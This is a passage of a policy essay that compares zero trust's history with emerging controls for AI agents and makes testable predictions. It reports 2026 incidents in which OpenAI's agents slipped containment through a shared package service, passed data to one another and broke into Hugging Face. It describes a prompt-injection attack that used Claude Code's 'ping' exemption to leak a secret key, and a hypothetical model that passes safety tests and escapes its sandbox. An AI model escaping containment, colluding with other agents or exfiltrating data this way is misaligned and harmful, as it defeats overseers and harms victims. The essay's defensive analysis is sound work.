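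The guide also recommends a boundary around agents, limiting them where possible to an approved list of network addresses and sending their traffic through a monitored gateway. The gateway resembles a company's firewall, which mainly keeps outsiders out, but its purpose is to keep the agent in. This boundary is also more realistic than the one the Jericho Forum criticised, because a test environment needs few outside connections, whereas a company like BP had to let its contractors and partners in.

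Several of the recommendations match failures that the organisations had described over the summer.

| Recommendation | Related event in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limit communication between agents to intended channels | OpenAI's agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files |
| Tell agents the scope of the task and its limits | Anthropic's instructions did not specify which systems were in scope |
| Restrict network access, if possible to an approved list | AISI's agents had open internet access |
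| Set criteria for recognising incidents and rating their severity | OpenAI's staff let a run continue after the June alert |
| Work with independent auditors and evaluators | Outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI |

The guide is dated only October, so it appeared 2.7 to 3.7 months after agents first ran commands at Hugging Face on 11 July, and 2.4 to 3.4 months after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. The earliest known incident happened in January, about nine months before the guide, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. About three months is quick compared with the five months between the discovery of the SolarWinds breach and President Biden's order. However, Biden's order was binding on agencies, and a voluntary guide needs much less agreement within government.

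### What binds whom

The European Union has binding rules, but it has postponed the most relevant ones. Its AI Act requires measures such as record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in sensitive areas such as recruitment. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment moved these requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's announcement. Legislators had drafted it long before, so the postponement was not a response to the incidents.

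| Measure | Mainly for | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six large technology companies | Voluntary | Teams and auditors by 31 December 2026; standards by 31 January 2027 |
| October guidance | Laboratories and other testers of highly capable agents | Voluntary | Published October 2026 |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Organisations that use agents | Voluntary and unfinished | No final date |
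| US zero trust mandate | Federal agencies, including programs that request access to their systems | Binding | Main civilian deadline was September 2024 |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Companies that supply or use those systems | Binding once they apply | December 2027 and August 2028 |

The new US measures mostly cover laboratories, where the known incidents began, and do little for victims. A software company attacked by an escaped agent has no role in the Accord, and two of Anthropic's three original victims learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic told them. The guide calls for laboratories to coordinate with affected parties and notify the government, but it isn't binding. Other laws may require them to do so, including data breach laws and the AI Act's separate rules for developers of general-purpose models.

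Firms that use agents have even less specific direction. A European company with an agent that screens job applicants will have to meet the high-risk duties from December 2027. Another agent that pays the same company's invoices will probably fall outside the high-risk category, even though it can send money to the wrong account. An American company with the same invoice agent can choose to follow the October guidance, but the agencies wrote most of it for organisations with security teams, test environments and staff who can respond to an alert at any hour.

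## What the record predicts for agent controls

Agent controls now have voluntary government guidance, and several large companies have agreed to hire auditors, but nobody has finished a technical standard. Zero trust went through its stages in a different order and far more slowly.

| Stage | Zero trust | Time since previous stage | Agent controls, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First argument | Jericho Forum, January 2004 | – | Term "prompt injection", 2022 |
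| Name | Kindervag, September 2010 | 6 years 8 months | No settled name |
| Standard | NIST, August 2020 | 9 years 11 months | None; NIST concept paper in February 2026, voluntary guide in October |
| Mandate | Executive order, May 2021 | 9 months | No US mandate written for agents; EU duties for high-risk systems not yet in force |
| Deadline | September 2024 | 3 years 4 months | Voluntary dates in December 2026 and January 2027; EU duties from December 2027 |
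| Latest audit | GAO, November 2026 | 2 years 2 months | None; mostly vendors' surveys |

Zero trust therefore took 17 years to become a requirement, counting from the Forum's founding to the executive order. OMB's detailed instructions came eight months later.

The starting date for agents is a matter of judgement. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022. Government guidance on agent incidents came about four years after that, while NIST's zero trust document took more than sixteen years. But agent controls could build on earlier work. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a blog post by a security writer, traces least privilege to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, and zero trust had already turned the idea into standards and products.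 The four years are therefore weak evidence that institutions have become faster.

Some stages are also happening in a different order for agents. NIST defined zero trust four years before the main civilian deadline, but under the White House Accord, companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due. Investigators discovered the SolarWinds compromise four months after NIST published its definition, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while NIST's work on agent identity was at an early stage. Zero trust replaced a defence that companies already had, but many companies deployed agents before they had any defence designed for agents.

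Most organisations still run old and new defences side by side, and checks on individual agent actions will probably be added to existing controls without replacing them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) presents this history as one continuous movement, in which trust was decided first at the edge of the network, then at each request with BeyondCorp, then in the same way across the organisation with zero trust, and now at each action with agent controls. The direction is right, but the sequence was less orderly, since Kindervag named zero trust four years before Google described BeyondCorp.

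The five predictions below rely on the mechanisms behind these dates.

### Incidents will speed up controls that already exist

After a serious agent incident, governments and companies will mostly adopt controls that somebody has already specified. They did so after the OPM theft, when officials enforced existing login rules, and after SolarWinds, when they turned to a document NIST had recently published.

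Researchers had described the main agent controls before the summer of 2026. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argued that agent security should build on established principles such as least privilege and complete mediation (checking every request). Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that safety researchers had predicted such incidents for years, and that some experts thought only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would make policymakers act. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in a Fortune commentary (2026) that the break-in had been a matter of time.

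The October guide by NIST, NSA and CISA fits the prediction well. It cites existing NIST documents for nine of the ten technical measures under its first practice. The exception is the advice to tell agents the scope of their task and its limits. The count slightly overstates the fit, because one of the nine includes stopping agents from copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), which was never a concern in ordinary network security.

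The strongest counterargument comes from the same guide, which created the category of control incident. The agencies say a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas an AI system is the source of a control incident. The new category covers an agent that, without breaking into anything, makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine. Organisations that look for such events may need kinds of monitoring that no earlier standard describes.

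Incidents also don't reliably lead to action. Venture in Security's *Stop comparing safety and cybersecurity, they have very little in common* recounts Duo Security founder Dug Song's observation that attackers breach organisations the same way over and over. Aircraft crash the same way only once or twice, because investigators find the cause and manufacturers change the design. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that little about the Hugging Face break-in was new, and asks why it caught policymakers' attention. The prediction covers which controls people will choose once they act, but not which incident will make them act.

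The prediction is wrong if the three agencies revise their guide by the end of 2027 and most of the technical measures in the revision have no counterpart in an earlier standard.

### Controls that platforms switch on by default will spread fastest

Hosting companies brought HTTPS to millions of sites whose owners did nothing. SQL injection has a similar history. In this attack, someone types database commands into a web form, and a badly written site runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from what the visitor typed. David C writes that the attack was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010. It became rare only after a decade of break-ins led to better defaults.

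Agent software is still far from that point. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) examined four open-source agents and found that each had only some of the known protections. Combining the protections the four already have would improve security without new research. Until that happens, a developer who installs one of them gets whichever protections its maintainers chose.

Defaults spread mistakes just as efficiently. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Fernandes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but Anthropic had mistakenly exempted "ping", a command that tests whether another computer responds. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file telling the agent to read a secret key and then ping an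 internet address that included the key. Looking up that address sent the key to the attacker. Anyone relying on the default exemption was exposed.

The best argument against this prediction also comes from the history of HTTPS. Free certificates mattered mostly to small sites, because most popular sites bought their own. Large companies may likewise build their own agent controls before the platforms offer them, and those companies' agents may handle most of the money and sensitive data.

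The prediction can be tested fairly only if platforms first make sandboxing the default. If two widely used agents have run in a sandbox by default for at least a year by December 2028, an independent survey of their users could then test it. The prediction is wrong if the survey finds that sandboxes are less common than separate agent identities, which each company has to set up itself.

### Identity and logging will come before limits on actions

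The US government began zero trust with login and left isolation until later, partly because officials could count working identity cards. The Defense Department has since adopted a similar order. Its *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) divides the 91 target activities into three phases. Components first collect information about their data, applications and users (14 activities), then establish a secure foundation (36), and only then begin to integrate the main zero trust tools (41).

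Advice on agents follows much the same order. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs, advises asking whose identity an agent acts under, how much damage it could do, and whether they can tell its actions from a user's. It recommends giving an agent to a small group and monitoring the records before extending access.

Limits on single actions need much more information. Valente and Zalewski imagine a sales agent that tries to open a highly sensitive strategy document. Under BeyondCorp the request succeeds because the agent and the employee using it both have valid credentials. Google's proposed design would also consider that the employee handles only financial services accounts in the Northeast and that the document is used only in company-level financial reporting. To do this, the system needs a current description of everyone's work and every document's sensitivity.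 Software has to prepare most of that in advance because there is too little time to do so during the request.

In a survey of 1,253 security professionals by the vendor Netskope, reported by Raconteur, 9 percent said their organisation could stop a harmful agent action before it finished, and another 24 percent said it could block some such actions. Thirty-five percent said they found out only from logs afterwards, and 32 percent said they could not see agents' actions at all.

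This is the least certain of the five predictions, mainly because of human approval. Approval limits individual actions, and in the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey it was more common than separate identities for agents, so it came first. The prediction holds only for automatic limits, and only weakly. Software checks were four percentage points less common than separate identities, too small a difference to mean much in a survey of that size.

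This prediction would be wrong if, by the end of 2027, a survey not sponsored by a vendor found that more organisations could automatically block harmful actions than could trace an action to a particular agent.

### The label will widen

Vendors are already extending the name "zero trust" to agents. Cisco published the white paper *Zero Trust for Agentic AI* (2026) in March, and Anthropic followed with *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) in May. In June, Zscaler's *Zero Trust for AI Agents* (2026) quoted Anthropic's white paper and called zero trust "the only model built for what's next". In *Zero Trust for AI Agents Is Not the Problem*, Barry (2026) doubts that the framework fits the problem and reports that Cisco offers its version through Duo, its identity management product. Chase Cunningham, who had earlier widened zero trust at Forrester, has written a paper extending it to autonomous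 AI. Dasher (2026) summarises that paper for the vendor Cequence in *Agentic AI Does Not Mean Abandoning Zero Trust*.

Accounts of zero trust's history change along with the label. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* calls the security advice in Anthropic's white paper competent but criticizes its history of zero trust for jumping from Marsh's 1994 thesis to NIST's 2020 document, leaving out the Jericho Forum and Kindervag. The white paper also gives all federal agencies a 2027 deadline that applies only to the military, and it attaches tips about Claude Code to long-established practices. A manager who learns about zero trust from the white paper could easily associate it with Claude Code.

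Vendors might instead drop the name "zero trust". Netskope's *Agents Deserve A Place In Every Zero Trust Strategy* (2026) found that "Trust our AI" and "Trust our agents" had replaced the zero trust slogans seen a few years earlier at the RSA Conference, a large security trade fair. "Least agency" could become the next fashionable label. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, promotes the phrase, which means limiting what an agent can do and deciding how closely a person watches it.

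The test should cover only the label "zero trust", because a prediction that could switch to another label would be impossible to refute. The sample should be the ten largest security vendors that used the term for agents in 2026. If most of them have stopped using it by the end of 2027, or use it only for products that check individual actions, the label has not widened.

### Reported compliance will run ahead of working controls

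Organisations will say they have adopted agent controls well before the controls work on most of their agents. Federal agencies reported being 87 percent of the way to zero trust two years before auditors found most of their plans incomplete.

The Netskope survey shows how the same thing could happen with agents. Raconteur reports that 62 percent of organisations already apply zero trust principles to AI security in some form. A board that hears this figure may feel reassured, though only 9 percent could reliably stop a harmful action. A company can say it applies the principles once it has written a policy, whether or not it can stop such an action.

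Customer demand adds to the problem. *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* describes selling advice on AI security to organisations, most of which had little interest in long-term safety but would pay for help with data privacy, regulatory compliance and their reputation. It treats these as different signs of the same underlying problem, which is often true. But a client paying for compliance can stop once it has the documents.

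HTTPS is the strongest counterexample. A browser can tell whether a connection is encrypted, so a site can't merely claim to use encryption. Agents could be easier to inspect than networks because they leave detailed records. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of old transcripts for incidents, and an auditor could check thousands of past actions in the same way to see whether a control had worked.

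The prediction will be refuted if, by the end of 2028, independent auditors test random samples of agents at ten or more companies that report full adoption and find the controls working on at least 95 percent of the sampled agents. If nobody runs such a test, the lack of a refutation won't be evidence that the prediction was right.

### Where agents differ from networks

An agent can do harm with access that its owner properly gave it. For this reason, *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a paper about agents on supercomputers, calls zero trust's checks necessary but insufficient. Fernandes and colleagues analysed eleven real attacks on agents and judged that information flowed where it should not have in all of them, while only about half broke least privilege. A company could set every permission correctly and still be open to several of these attacks.

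This weakens the prediction that incidents will mostly speed up existing controls. SQL injection had a remedy, but David C calls comparing it with prompt injection dangerous because prompt injection may never have a complete one. Incidents can still hasten measures that limit the damage, such as reducing an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An invoice agent reading a stranger's email would then have no more access than the stranger. But if such measures prove too weak or too restrictive, people will look for new ones. The difference between the two attacks also makes it more likely that identity controls will come before limits on actions, which are harder, and that companies with perfect records of their agents' identities will overestimate their safety.

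A second difference is that a few laboratories supply most of the models. This strengthens the prediction about defaults, because one laboratory's settings can protect everyone who uses its agent software. However, the laboratory can't know which suppliers a company trusts, so customers will still have to set most permissions. Relying on a few laboratories also has risks, as the ping mistake shows. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly calls policies to keep dangerous AI from spreading brittle, because they depend on a single chokepoint, and favours distributing defences across society. But auditors can examine six companies more easily than thousands, so the gap between reported and working controls may be smaller at the laboratories than among their customers.

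Agents also change within months. If a laboratory released a new model every four months, a mandate that took 17 years would arrive after 51 releases. Even the 32 months between OMB's memo and its deadline would span eight. Slow rule-making favours controls that are ready when an incident happens, which supports the first prediction. The compliance gap also widens, because an audit may describe an agent that the company has since replaced. Controls outside the model should stay useful for longer. Fernandes and colleagues assume nothing about how a model will behave, so a company could change models and keep the same limits on payments.

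AI could also speed up the adoption of controls. Valente and Zalewski want AI to compile and update the descriptions of work and documents that their design requires. If that works, limits on individual actions could follow identity controls within months, and the expected order would hardly matter. But Fernandes and colleagues warn that when a model writes the rules, nobody can yet guarantee that the rules match what people intended.

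Strict controls can also stop an agent from doing the work it was bought for, whereas zero trust freed employees from the VPN. Information-flow control, for example, labels data and tracks where it goes. When a model reads a confidential contract and a public web page together, nobody can tell which of them influenced each sentence it writes, so the cautious solution is to give the whole output both labels. After a few more documents, all its output has every label, and the agent can send almost nothing to anyone.

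This weakens the prediction about defaults, because a platform has a reason to leave its most restrictive controls off. It strengthens the prediction about logging, because logs don't interrupt the agent's work. It also makes buyers more tempted to comply only on paper, because a written policy doesn't make the agent less useful.

Finally, some failures may leave nobody able to learn from them. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* describes a hypothetical case in which developers' safety methods work on one model but fail on a far more capable successor. A little experimenting would show the developers how to fix the methods, but the new model passes the tests that caught the old one's faults and escapes from a well-guarded sandbox before they can do it.

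After every breach in the history of zero trust, the victims could investigate and rebuild. That record therefore supports the prediction about incidents only for recoverable failures, and it can't show how often unrecoverable ones might occur. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy analysis, calls the July break-in a "clear warning shot" and predicts that more significant incidents will follow. Waiting for incidents to justify controls was expensive with zero trust and could be disastrous with very capable agents.

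### The published debate over the analogy

Security specialists disagree more about how long their field's principles will be enough for AI than about whether those principles apply. Fernandes and colleagues want designers to treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an unfamiliar program. The model proposes an action, and separate software checks it against fixed rules. They argue that training a model to resist attacks can't replace this check, because determined attackers have repeatedly got past such training.

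*Security Mindset*, by someone who has worked in computer security since 2000, says that security "doesn't happen by accident" and expects the same of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. The parallel is closer for a finished agent than for its training process, which may produce a bad model but doesn't look for ways around its designers' rules as an intruder would.

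*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* argues that zero trust needs no rewrite for agents because a strategy based on first principles can absorb new technology. Sean Connelly, a co-author of NIST's zero trust document, has recommended a design test from Anthropic's white paper, which is to ask whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. A tedious obstacle may deter a person but not an agent that can keep trying. The post responds that obstacles still have some value because running an agent costs money, but it accepts the test as probably true enough for now.

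The most serious objection is that capable agents will find weaknesses in whatever confines them, as OpenAI's did. Fernandes and colleagues answer that OpenAI had not applied the principles across the whole system, so its agents' escape doesn't show that the principles are ineffective. OpenAI had blocked direct connections to the internet, but the agents could reach a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests for them. Agents in separate test runs could also leave data there for one another.

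This explains the incident convincingly, but it is a weaker defence of containment, because almost any escape can be described as an incomplete application of the principles, and incomplete application is normal in large organisations. The paper acknowledges that complete checks are hard to build, particularly around large shared services. Its better argument is that people can read explicit rules, analyse them and tighten them without accidentally permitting something the old rules prohibited. Nobody can do this reliably with a model's training.

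Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about familiar controls. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that least privilege, auditing, monitoring and automatic shut-offs apply to AI as they do to other software. They reject human approval of every action, because either reviewers end up approving actions without properly checking them or a less careful competitor wins. They expect market forces to drive most of the improvement, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and they expect regulation to fill the gaps. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did well and its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and was due to shut down. But cars may be a favourable case because crashes are public, whereas a company can run an agent with too much access for years without anyone noticing.

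The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads, and cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. It agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human ability, but argues that a much more capable adversary would break assumptions that ordinary cybersecurity depends on: that defenders can fully trust some of their own tools, that attackers will spend only limited resources on any one target, and that attackers can't escape or overturn the legal order. The group prefers a comparison with espionage, where an agency has to secure its computers and also make sure its own staff aren't working for the enemy.

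Narayanan and Kapoor already answered part of this in their essay. They don't expect AI to become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI, and if they are right, the adversary that the AI Futures Project describes will never appear. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about future capabilities, which the history of network security does little to predict. The July break-in provides some evidence for each side. The agents were capable enough to get past barriers that OpenAI had built deliberately, but they did it through a shared service with too much access, a weakness that any network auditor would recognise.

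The tests proposed here are due in 2027 and 2028. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, the comparison with ordinary security would still hold then. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that AI would begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, and it has since shortened its forecasts. If the project is right, the comparison could stop being useful before the last test is complete.
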